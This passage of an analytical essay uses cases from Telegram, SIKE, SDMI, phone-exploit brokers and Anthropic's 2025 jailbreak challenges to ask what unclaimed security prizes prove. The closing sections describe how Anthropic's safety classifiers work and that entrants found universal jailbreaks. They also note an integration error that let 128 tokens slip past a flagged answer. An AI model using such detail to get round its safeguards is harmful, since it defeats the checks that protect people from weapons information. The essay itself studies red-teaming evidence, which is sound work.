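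A Telegram representative replied that the researchers "did not discover a way to decipher messages". That is true, but deciphering messages was the contests' win condition, and the researchers were looking for a broader range of weaknesses. An attacker who can swap the order of two messages, so that a "yes" appears to answer a different question, can do damage without reading either message.

Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) announced that nobody had won the second contest. The company argued that open source code and good documentation let outsiders scrutinize a system, and that contests give them a reason to. It also released a command that revealed the key to any contest chat, so people could check that the messages were genuine.

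The defence has some support. The first contest drew attention to the protocol, and within days an outsider had found its worst known flaw. But he was paid through an open-ended reward of $500 to $100,000 or more for any report that led Telegram to change its code or settings. Telegram has kept a bounty of that kind running since 2014. The contests advertised the bounty, which produced the evidence. The lack of a contest winner supports only the claim that nobody who came forward could read the chosen messages. It may well be that nobody at all could have, since the later academic work didn't find a way to do it either.

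### SIKE

The rules of Microsoft's SIKE contest had none of these problems. SIKE, short for Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. It grew out of a 2011 protocol called SIDH. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to replace methods such as RSA that a large quantum computer would break.

SIKE is like a walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves, which are equations widely used in cryptography. Links called isogenies join some pairs of curves. Alice starts from a public curve, takes a secret series of steps, and publishes the curve where she ends up. Bob does the same. An eavesdropper knows where each walk began and ended, and has to find the route.

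On 9 June 2021 Microsoft published two instances of SIKE, both much smaller than those meant for actual use (*SIKE Cryptographic Challenge*, 2021). It offered $5,000 for breaking the smaller, $IKEp182, and $50,000 for the larger, $IKEp217. The number in each name is the size in bits of the prime that the instance uses. Entrants had to recover the secret that Alice and Bob would share. Whatever method they used, they also had to describe it and the computing power it took, which neither FEAL's contest nor Todd's SHA-1 bounty required.

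Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the $5,000 prize for the $IKEp182 challenge after 80 days. *Revisiting Meet-in-the-Middle Cryptanalysis of SIDH/SIKE with Application to the $IKEp182 Challenge* describes their attack, which used a standard method. They listed every curve reachable in half the steps from the starting point and every curve reachable in half the steps from the end point, then looked for one that appeared in both lists. This took under 10 core-years and 256 tebibytes of storage. Their contribution was to make the method efficient on disks. Other researchers had concluded that it needed too much storage to be worth using.

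They estimated that the larger instance would take about 2^55 steps, against 2^45 for the smaller, which is 1,024 times as much work, or up to about 10,000 core-years. At the $25 to $250 per core-year used earlier for RSA, the computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million, not counting storage. The $50,000 prize would have covered at most a fifth of that, so anyone who knew the published methods would have expected it to go unclaimed.

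SIKE's supporters had meanwhile grown more confident. In 2021 Craig Costello, a Microsoft researcher on the SIKE team, marked ten years of SIDH with a paper defending it. He argued that a decade of analysis had produced no serious break, and that more careful accounting had raised the estimated computation needed to attack it on ordinary computers. He also presented the two challenges and urged the designers of rival systems to issue their own. Udovenko and Vitto mention that Longa, Wang and Szefer thought the official security estimates were so cautious that SIKE could use smaller and faster parameters.

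On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its process. On 22 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium, claimed the $50,000.

### The extra points

Alice and Bob have to arrive at the same secret although neither knows the other's route. To make this possible, each publishes more than the end point of their walk. Alice also publishes where her walk sends two of Bob's reference points, and Bob does the same for two of hers. The general problem of finding a route between two curves doesn't include this extra information.

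Cryptographers knew that the extra points were a possible weakness. In the slides of a talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed an earlier attack on versions of SIDH in which one person's walk is much longer than the other's, and another in which the attacker sends doctored keys to somebody who reuses a key. Neither affected SIKE when used as its designers intended.

Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to use the points to test a guess about part of the route. The attacker guesses Bob's first few steps, then uses the guess and the published points to build a long chain of maps. The chain starts with a pair of curves, merges them into a single surface, and passes from one surface to the next. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that if the guess is right, the last surface will split back into a pair of curves. If the guess is wrong, it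 almost certainly won't, because surfaces that split are extremely rare.

The attacker can therefore find Bob's secret key a piece at a time, checking each piece before she moves on to the next. In SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed for real use, the key has 137 digits in base three. In the basic form of the attack, she guesses two digits at a time, which gives nine possibilities, and needs about 300 tests to find the whole key. If she could check only complete keys, there would be 3^137 possibilities.

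The table compares the work the older method needs, which grows as the fourth root of the prime, with the running times that Castryck and Decru reported for a single processor core.

| Version | Role | Steps by the older method | Time for the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 | $5,000 challenge | 2^45 | 4 minutes |
| $IKEp217 | $50,000 challenge | 2^55 | 6 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | NIST's lowest security level | about 2^108 | 62 minutes |
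| SIKEp751 | NIST's highest security level | about 2^188 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

With the older method, SIKEp434 should have taken 2^63 times as much work to break as the smaller challenge. With the new method, it took about 15 times as long. Microsoft designed its instances to show how the work needed to break them grows with size, and they did so accurately, but only for the older method, which no longer mattered. Extrapolating from small RSA numbers has the same limit.

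Castryck and Decru published their paper about a week after claiming the prize. Just before posting it, they learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas, so the break would probably have come fairly soon without them. Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) offered to solve the $50,000 challenge live during a talk to other mathematicians, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*.

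### What an observer could have concluded in June 2022

In June 2022, an observer judging SIKE had better evidence than most unclaimed prizes provide. Someone had already solved one challenge with a known method and about the expected amount of computing, which confirmed the estimates for that method. The other challenge was still open after a year. Solving it by known methods would have cost far more than the $50,000 prize, so its survival added no evidence about those methods. It did suggest that nobody both had a much faster attack and was willing to reveal it, because such a person could have collected the $50,000 and fame for a few minutes of computing. As far as anyone knows, that was correct until shortly before the prize was claimed.

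The observer couldn't conclude that no shortcut existed. SIDH had stood for about eleven years. If breaks arrive at a constant average rate, eleven years without one support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the average wait is longer than about 3.7 years. A system with an average wait of 3.7 years has a 24% chance of being broken in the next twelve months, and Costello's decade could not rule out a risk that large. This calculation also assumes that each year brought as much analysis as the last, but Udovenko and Vitto noted that the field had only recently begun to attract attention, so the earlier years had brought less.

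The decade SIDH survived is also weaker evidence of its security if the people looking for attacks all lacked the same knowledge. Kani's theorem was 14 years old when SIDH appeared, but it comes from a part of geometry that few cryptographers had reason to know. Having twice as many people improve the older method would not have helped much in finding the attack that used the theorem.

Researchers also had little warning that SIKE would be broken. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer quoted in an article that StatNano (2022) reposted, said that serious attacks on a system usually come soon after people begin to study it, or after a series of partial results has weakened it. He saw neither with SIKE, which went from "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" to a total break. The partial attacks on the extra points were a hint, though a much clearer one in hindsight.

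Better rules would have helped in the FEAL and Telegram contests, but not in Microsoft's. A careful reader could have found the gaps in the FEAL and Telegram rules on the day each contest opened. Miyaguchi named the attack that his rules excluded in his own paper, and Marlinspike published his objection while the first Telegram contest was still running. NTT could have fixed most of the problem by handing out more text. Microsoft's rules had no such gap, and the new attack won the prize when it appeared.

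Breaking an encryption system also exposes messages sent before the break. Anyone who had recorded SIKE traffic in June 2022 could recover the keys that August and read it. Data that must stay secret for twenty years needs a system that will hold that long, and the unclaimed $50,000 was evidence about only the thirteen months since Microsoft offered it. Microsoft Research's *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation (SIKE)* (2018), the project's own page, now opens with a warning that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used".

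## Breaks that were not handed in for the prize

The mathematicians who broke SIKE claimed Microsoft's $50,000 prize and published their attack about a week later, so anyone following the contest learned that the system was insecure. People following a contest don't learn of a break when the prize has conditions the successful entrant won't accept, or when someone else will pay more for the same break.

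### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting digital music and offered $10,000 for each. Four of the six were watermarks, small changes to a recording that listeners can't hear but a music player can detect. A player that found the mark could refuse to copy the song.

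Entrants had about three weeks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second song with it. Entrants had to make a copy of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could check whether an attempt had worked using an online program called an oracle. Each result took six to eight hours, according to eWeek's *Sound Hack?* (2001), and when an attempt failed, entrants couldn't tell whether the mark was still detectable or the sound quality was too poor.

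Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, entered with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. Schneier had said that academics never bother with secret designs, but this group saw the contest as a rare chance to learn what SDMI was doing. In Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, the group describes how it defeated all four watermarks, with confirmation from the oracles:

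- For the first, they measured how the mark had changed the first song and reversed the same change in the second.
- The second mark left gaps at certain frequencies, and they filled the gaps in.
- The third consisted of short bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz. They filtered out that part of the sound, and in a separate attack shifted the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter tone.
- For the fourth, they stretched and squeezed the song's timing by at most 0.6 milliseconds.

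They reached no conclusive results on the other two technologies. The oracle for one rejected even the correct examples SDMI had provided, and SDMI never repaired it. The other came with no music to study.

*Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and 'inherently vulnerable'* (The Register, 2000) describes a second stage that entrants had to complete to collect any money. They received more tracks but no oracle, and had to send SDMI their results with an explanation of the method. SDMI would then offer a share of the prize to anyone who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Felten's group refused. In an early draft of their paper, reposted in Stalder's *Lessons from the SDMI Challenge* (2001), they valued the prize at a few days of a security consultant's time, to be split among everyone who succeeded.

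In most contests the winner gets both the money and the reputation, so V and R both count in favour of entering. SDMI made entrants choose between them. An academic who signed its non-disclosure agreement would give up a paper, so R moved to the other side of the inequality as her outside option. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stayed out, telling eWeek that "no researcher is going to sign an NDA". Two French researchers, Julien Stern and Julien Boeuf, also declined to sign. They said they had defeated all four watermarks and, according to Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, published a detailed account of one attack.

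### What the list of winners showed

SDMI received 447 submissions. In November 2000 its executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said that three of the six technologies had survived, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). Entrants had broken two by SDMI's standards, although the judges couldn't make one of those attacks work on other music. The vendor of the sixth had withdrawn it. HITS Daily Double's *SDMI AWARDS COMPUTER HACKERS* reported that SDMI eventually paid two hackers $5,000 each for the same technology and kept all five remaining technologies under consideration, including the broken one.

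Felten's group defeated four watermarks but didn't collect the prize, so the list of winners made the technologies look stronger than they were. The list suggested that one technology in five was weak and that the other four had withstood hundreds of attempts. At least two of those four had failed against Felten's group, even if the withdrawn technology and the one SDMI paid for were both watermarks.

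On 24 October, Verance announced that its watermark had survived the challenge. Felten's group had traced one of the watermarks it had defeated to a patent held by a company that had become part of Verance.

SDMI had a case, because it required attacks to leave the sound good enough for expert listeners, known as "golden ears", and to work repeatedly. Craver and colleagues conceded that people still disagreed about whether their attacks had damaged the music too much. They knew that the listeners had passed their attacks on only one of the four marks. They were confident that they could do better with more marked music to practise on. A pirate would have had plenty of it, and a player that could test each attempt immediately. The contest was also harder than real piracy because its rules let entrants use the files only during the three weeks, a limit unlikely to have stopped a pirate.

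Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, asked why anyone should trust SDMI's remaining schemes even if only two had been broken. He also noted that one person who can strip the marks can post the clean music for everyone else. The 445 failed submissions are therefore little reassurance, because the security of a copy-protection scheme hardly depends on the ability of the typical entrant.

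### The lawsuit over the paper

The group planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten on behalf of the SDMI Foundation. He warned that publishing could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law against providing tools or information for getting round copy protection. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel and to the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the workshop's programme chair worked.

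He based his argument on the agreement entrants had accepted when they downloaded the music. SDMI had waived its right to sue, including under the DMCA, but only over attacks on the files it supplied. The agreement had no terms on publishing the results, so he claimed that the waiver didn't cover publication. The researchers withdrew the paper on the morning of their talk. Felten said that litigation was "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain, regardless of the merits of the other side's case".

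They then asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001) told the judge in June that they had repeatedly said publicly that they did not intend to sue. The group presented the paper at a security conference that August, after the industry had promised not to sue. The court dismissed the case in November. The researchers decided not to appeal, citing assurances from the industry and the government, according to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). They would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The government had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying such technologies, but that statement protects later researchers less than a judgment would.

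The legal risk in this case came from disclosure, and nobody threatened the group for breaking the watermarks. Someone who broke them and quietly passed the method to pirates would have given Oppenheim no workshop presentation to object to. Kesan and Hayes made a broader complaint in *Bugs in the Market* (2016), that governments hoard undisclosed flaws while letting software vendors sue researchers who plan to demonstrate flaws at conferences. In the entry condition, L can therefore be larger for someone who reports a break than for someone who sells it.

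The public did learn that the watermarks were weak, because Felten's group had announced its success in October 2000, before anyone threatened it. The group also had tenured professors, a university's lawyers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation behind it. A student working alone might have deleted the files and said nothing, and the list of winners would have been the same.

### Several buyers for one exploit

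Felten's group gave up at most $40,000, or $10,000 per watermark, to keep the right to publish a paper. People who can break into phones weigh much larger sums. They can report a flaw to the maker, demonstrate it at a contest, or sell it to a broker, who resells it to customers such as governments. The most valuable exploits are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open or tap anything. Taking over a modern phone this way usually requires a chain of several flaws, each getting the attacker past another layer of protection.

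In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote takeover of an iPhone, and in November it announced that a team had won. It published neither the exploit nor the winners' names, so outsiders had only its announcement as evidence. If the claim was true, then by Schechter's reasoning breaking an iPhone cost at most about $1 million at the time.

Prices have risen since. The brokers' prices from 2016 onwards in the table come from Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. The Pwn2Own prizes come from INCIBE's *Record-breaking rewards for WhatsApp vulnerabilities* (2025) and Security.NL's *Pwn2Own biedt 300.000 dollar voor hack WhatsApp, iPhone en Google Pixel*.

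| Year | Buyer or contest | Target | Top price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | Remote takeover of an iPhone | $1 million |
| 2016 | Brokers | Any | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Brokers | Any | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Pwn2Own Ireland | Zero-click attack on WhatsApp | $300,000 |
| 2025 | Pwn2Own Ireland | Zero-click attack on WhatsApp | $1 million |
| 2025 | Apple | Chain comparable to commercial spyware | $2 million before bonuses |
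| 2026 | Pwn2Own Ireland | WhatsApp, iPhone 17 or Pixel 10 | $300,000 |
| 2026 | Brokers | Zero-click chain on a phone | Up to $9 million |

Apple announced its $2 million maximum in October 2025 and said bonuses could raise an award above $5 million, for example if the attack also defeated Lockdown Mode, the iPhone's strictest security setting.

The brokers' figures call for some caution. Vlcek had a reason to quote high prices, because he runs a company that sells software for finding flaws and was arguing that finding them is still valuable. A top price is also an advertisement, and brokers rarely reveal what they have paid. The price depends on what governments will spend as well as on how hard the work is, so $9 million isn't an estimate of the cost to break a phone.

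According to Vlcek, buyers pay for exclusivity, since a flaw is worth millions while few people know about it and almost nothing once everybody does. Contests and bug bounties pass flaws to the maker, who repairs them, so a seller can't collect from a broker and then from Apple without cheating the broker.

### The WhatsApp entry that never appeared

Pwn2Own is a series of contests in which researchers demonstrate new exploits live, within a time limit. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contests and reports the flaws to the makers of the affected products. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, sponsored the Irish event in October 2025, which offered $1 million for a zero-click takeover of WhatsApp.

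One researcher, Eugene of Team Z3, had a slot to attempt it on Thursday 23 October. The organisers first said that travel problems had delayed him, then announced that the team had withdrawn because it "did not feel their research was ready to publicly demonstrate" (SecurityWeek, 2025). Meta was still interested in the research, and the team agreed to share it privately. WhatsApp later described what it had received as two "low-risk bugs" and said it was disappointed by the withdrawal, according to the podcast Daily Security Review. Paganini's *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750* notes that Eugene couldn't answer in detail because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

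The exploit most likely didn't work well enough. The team's stated reason and WhatsApp's description both support this, and a person with a working exploit would have given up $1 million by not demonstrating it. However, WhatsApp had an interest in playing down the bugs, and the agreement stopped the one person who could have contradicted it from doing so.

There is no public evidence that he sold the exploit to anyone else. Sharing the research with Meta would also have ruined such a sale, unless he gave Meta the minor flaws and kept the important ones. Outsiders can't rule that out, because only Meta, the team and perhaps the organisers know what he handed over. The non-disclosure agreement kept the public from learning much from a failed attempt, whereas SDMI's kept a successful team from claiming the prize.

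Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, had reported a WhatsApp flaw to Meta that September, outside the contest. An attacker could add victims to a group and send a file that their phones downloaded automatically. In the worst case, the file might have let the attacker reach other parts of the system, but nobody demonstrated a full takeover. Meta partly fixed the flaw in November, Google then made it public, and Meta later completed the fix, according to Punto Informatico's *WhatsApp, bug risolto*.

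In 2019 the Israeli spyware company NSO Group used a WhatsApp flaw to infect about 1,400 devices, and in 2025 an American court permanently barred it from targeting the app or its users. In 2026 Meta accused it of targeting users again with malicious links and asked the court to hold it in contempt, according to The Indian Express' *How Israel's NSO changed Pegasus attack strategy to target WhatsApp accounts*. NSO would never have handed in an exploit for $1 million. It may have used links, which victims have to tap, because it had no working zero-click attack on WhatsApp or because it was saving one for more important targets.

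The organisers cut the WhatsApp prize to $300,000 for 2026. An unclaimed prize of that size would be weaker evidence than the unclaimed $1 million, because researchers would have less reason to turn down other buyers.

### How a broker changes the sums

Suppose a researcher can try to build a zero-click exploit chain for a phone for $500,000, including the value of her time, and succeeds half the time. If nobody can do it for less, the cost to break the phone is $1 million. If we ignore reputation and legal costs and assume she always collects any prize she earns, a prize above $1 million is worth trying for, even if it is the only money on offer.

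If a broker also advertises $9 million, she won't count on getting all of it, since the broker may haggle or the maker may repair one of the flaws before the sale. Suppose she expects $5.4 million for a working chain. Her outside option, O, is then half of that less the $500,000 cost of an attempt, or $2.2 million. By the entry condition, she will work for the prize only if it exceeds (c + O) / q, or ($500,000 + $2.2 million) / 0.5, which is $5.4 million.

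The phone still costs $1 million to break, but the prize needed to attract her has risen from $1 million to $5.4 million. A $2 million prize from Apple would go unclaimed, as would the $1 million that Zerodium offered in 2015.

When a prize is too small, capable people normally do other work, so the system stays unbroken for the time being. In this example the broker pays enough to justify the attempt, so the researcher makes it anyway, and the prize can go unclaimed while a working exploit is in use.

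Some capable people will refuse to sell to a broker, though, and the value of an unclaimed prize as evidence depends on how many do. Suppose the prize is $2 million, each capable person makes one attempt, and a phone is equally likely to be weak, as in the example, or too strong for anyone to break.

| Capable people who would refuse a broker | Chance the phone is weak if nobody claims |
|---|---|
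| None | 50% |
| One | 33% |
| Three | 11% |

A fourth such person would not try, because with three rivals her expected share of the prize would be less than the $500,000 cost of trying. Apple would have to offer a larger prize to get stronger evidence from people who refuse to sell to brokers.

### Reasons to take the smaller sum

In a footnote, Schechter considered what would happen if a tester sold an exploit to other buyers for less than the company's reward. He argued that one of them could buy it and collect the reward at a profit. This works only if the company accepts reports without asking who sent them, in which case the market price can't stay far below the reward.

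This protects a company whose reward is the highest price on offer, but not one that brokers outbid, since nobody will buy an exploit for $5 million to claim a $2 million reward. Contest rules can also block the resale. SDMI's winners had to explain their method and sign an agreement, which might have been awkward for a middleman who had bought somebody else's attack.

Reputation is a better reason to enter a public contest instead of selling to a broker. A researcher who wins at Pwn2Own can put it on her CV, while one who sells to a broker usually has to keep quiet. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, written around 2015, argued that this secrecy keeps many people out of the brokers' market, and that even hackers who sell to governments often choose a side and turn down higher offers from the other. HackerOne runs bug bounties, so it had an interest in saying that companies don't need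 to match the brokers' prices.

HackerOne also thought that companies couldn't match the brokers' prices. If companies paid six figures for individual flaws, it argued, developers and testers would quit to hunt for flaws, and nobody would be left to fix them. This limited what defenders could offer, and only buyers who wanted to use the flaws could pay more. Google and Apple have since gone past six figures for their most sensitive targets, so the limit was higher than HackerOne feared, but the brokers' top prices are higher still.

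Speed matters because someone else may find the same flaw. At Pwn2Own Ireland in 2025, one team broke into a storage device with a flaw that another entrant had already shown, which the organisers call a collision, and received $10,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025). A researcher who spends months negotiating with a broker risks getting nothing if the flaw is repaired in the meantime. Vlcek argued that AI tools increase this risk for easy flaws, because people who ask the same model the same question tend to get the same answers. The tools have less effect on flaws that only one team can find, which are the ones that sell for millions.

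Researchers also have legal reasons to prefer a company's prize to selling an exploit. Firms that use these exploits can spend years in court, as NSO has, and some researchers will not want their work to end up in such a case. But the SDMI letter shows that reporting a flaw can be risky too, so legal risk favours the prize only if the organiser has promised not to sue.

People accept less than the brokers' top prices. At Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, entrants earned $560,000 for exploits against Google's Pixel 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The maximum prize for a single attack on that phone was $300,000, a thirtieth of the $9 million that brokers advertised for an attack on a phone.

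The comparison exaggerates the discount, because the contest accepted attacks from close by, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and attacks through a web page the victim visits. A broker would pay much less for those than for a zero-click chain that works from anywhere. Still, several of the best teams were willing to hand exploits to Google for a few hundred thousand dollars. If none of them had claimed a prize on the Pixel 10, that would have been evidence about how hard such attacks were, though not about the $9 million kind.

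### Legal cover for people who test AI

People who test an AI model usually do so through an account with the company that runs it, under terms of use that typically forbid bypassing the safeguards. If the company notices the attempts, it can close the account, perhaps before the tester has anything to report. It could also sue. Someone who finds a jailbreak might therefore reasonably keep it quiet rather than admit to breaking the rules.

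In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who followed the company's rules for reporting flaws, and the technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. Because malicious users would claim to be researchers, Longpre and co-authors suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they had closed.

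HackerOne published safe-harbour terms for AI research in early 2026. Companies that adopt them agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The terms bind only those companies, so a tester has to check whether each company has adopted them.

A promise of this kind may not cover publishing the results. SDMI gave its entrants a safe harbour for attacking the music files, but Oppenheim threatened Felten's group over publication. A company that authorises testing can likewise forbid testers to discuss the results, as OpenAI has done in its private bounties. A tester who accepts such terms gets legal cover and perhaps a payment, but the public doesn't learn what she found.

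Contestants at Pwn2Own attack AI products with the organiser's permission. The May 2026 contest in Berlin included AI coding agents as targets for the first time, among them Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). The products' makers have 90 days to release a fix before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the flaws.

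## Anthropic's jailbreak challenges of 2025

Between August 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic ran two tests in which outsiders could win money by defeating the same kind of safeguard on its Claude models. In the first, 183 people worked for two months and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a second test to everyone, and within a week four entrants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Both results are consistent with a universal jailbreak taking a few thousand hours of crowd effort.

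### What the classifiers do

Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks often get past it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a second layer of defence that uses classifiers, programs that in this case sort text into harmful and harmless. One classifier checks what the user sends and can block it before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, rechecks it after every word or piece of a word, and cuts it off if it looks too dangerous.

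The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on examples written by another model. That model followed a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. The rules in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

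In a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, Claude blocked 14% without classifiers and more than 95% with them. Tests like this show little about what a determined person could invent, so Anthropic also needed people to attack the system.

Sharma and colleagues cared most about universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a weapon needs help with nearly every step and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A universal jailbreak in effect gives that person a model with no safeguards.

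They illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent, and the result matters much less if the attacker can find the missing answers elsewhere.

### Two months with an invited crowd

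The bounty began in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic ran it through HackerOne on a system it had not yet released. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, choosing most of them with the help of a Claude model that scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

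Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An AI grader scored each answer on a checklist of key details, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

Anthropic received 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across multiple reports.

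Nobody won the top reward, but Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. As in Schechter's procedure, the record of payments makes this result better evidence than an ordinary unclaimed prize.

The result is weaker evidence that a usable product would resist jailbreaks, because a model can withstand any jailbreak contest by refusing every request. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to have sold it.

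One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers to the model. The error let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count the report because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is a fair way to test a classifier, but an attacker could have exploited the error just as well as a flaw in the classifiers.

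The rules also gave participants little reason to keep improving an attack, since they got paid once an answer had half the detail. Many of the best-scoring answers scored well because of weaknesses in the grading and, on inspection, were less useful than an unguarded model's. So the bounty may have made the partial successes look more valuable than they were, and the same people might have done better for more money.

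Anthropic estimated the hours participants worked from usage logs. It divided time into blocks, counted a participant as working in any block with at least one query, and chose the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's advertised figure of "more than 3,000 hours" matches the low end of that range, which is a sensible choice because people may exaggerate their hours.

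### A week open to everyone

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try a demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Valen Tagliabue was the first, and a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, passed with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline universal, partly because it depended on his already knowing part of one answer. Andres Aldana passed without a universal jailbreak. The advertised prizes came to $30,000, and Anthropic added $25,000 for Senft-Grupp and Aldana, who hadn't qualified for either.

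If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have announced that nobody had beaten the system. If the 3,700 hours it counted were spread evenly over the week, the first five days had about 2,600 hours with no full pass, and the last two had about 1,100 hours with four. At a constant rate of one full pass per 925 hours, the average for the whole week, the chance of seeing none in the first 2,600 hours would be only about 6%.

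The chance of success probably rose during the week, because entrants learned from the grader's verdicts as they worked up through the levels and Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day. In ordinary bug bounties, by contrast, Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries come fastest at the start. A bounty hunter can report an easy flaw on the first day, but a break of the demo counted only when somebody had solved all eight levels.

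The even spread is only an assumption. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on 9 February that the first full pass had come after about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic gave almost the same totals for the entire demo. Unless nearly everyone had stopped working by 9 February, one set of figures is inexact. If Leike's figures were right, the first full pass took more than 2,600 hours.

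HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, but this includes only people who passed at least one level. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the demo, sending more than 800,000 messages over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The 339 spent about 11 hours each, and the other 13,621 averaged about half an hour.

Anthropic had a reason to exclude most visitors, since playing with a demo for ten minutes is hardly an attack. But its filter also excluded anyone who worked for days without passing the first level, and those hours belong in an estimate of how hard the system is to break. The invited bounty's filter avoided this problem because it selected people by how much they had tried, not by whether they had succeeded.

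### Whether the two results conflict

The tests differed in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 counted, out of 13,960 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700, or more than 10,000 for everyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
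| Feedback | Which answers had passed, with one retry | An automatic verdict each time |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Full passes | None | Four, one of them universal |

The classifiers probably differed too. By February Anthropic had built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model. Like the demo, it covered chemical weapons. If the demo used that version, entrants faced a far more permissive system than the one that had refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

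Even if the two systems were equally strong, the bounty could easily have produced no universal jailbreak while the demo produced one. By the T/3 bound, 3,000 hours without a success imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least about 1,000 hours per universal jailbreak. The demo produced one in 3,700 hours. If that is the true average for both systems, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. If participants spent 4,720 hours on the bounty, which is the central estimate, the chance is 28%.

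The comparison looks different if more of the February passes count as successes.

| Successes counted in the demo | Hours per success | Chance of none in 3,000 hours | Chance of none in 4,720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 44% | 28% |
| The universal and borderline ones | 1,850 | 20% | 8% |
| All four full passes | 925 | 4% | 0.6% |

The universal jailbreak is the fairest comparison, because the bounty required one method that answered all ten questions. If the bounty had also accepted a different jailbreak for each question, and still nobody had passed, the results would be hard to reconcile without assuming that the prototype was stronger or its questions were harder.

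The demo proved that the system could be broken, but a rate based on its single success is also very uncertain. One success in 3,700 hours is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 660 to about 146,000 hours per success.

### Easier or harder than a real attack

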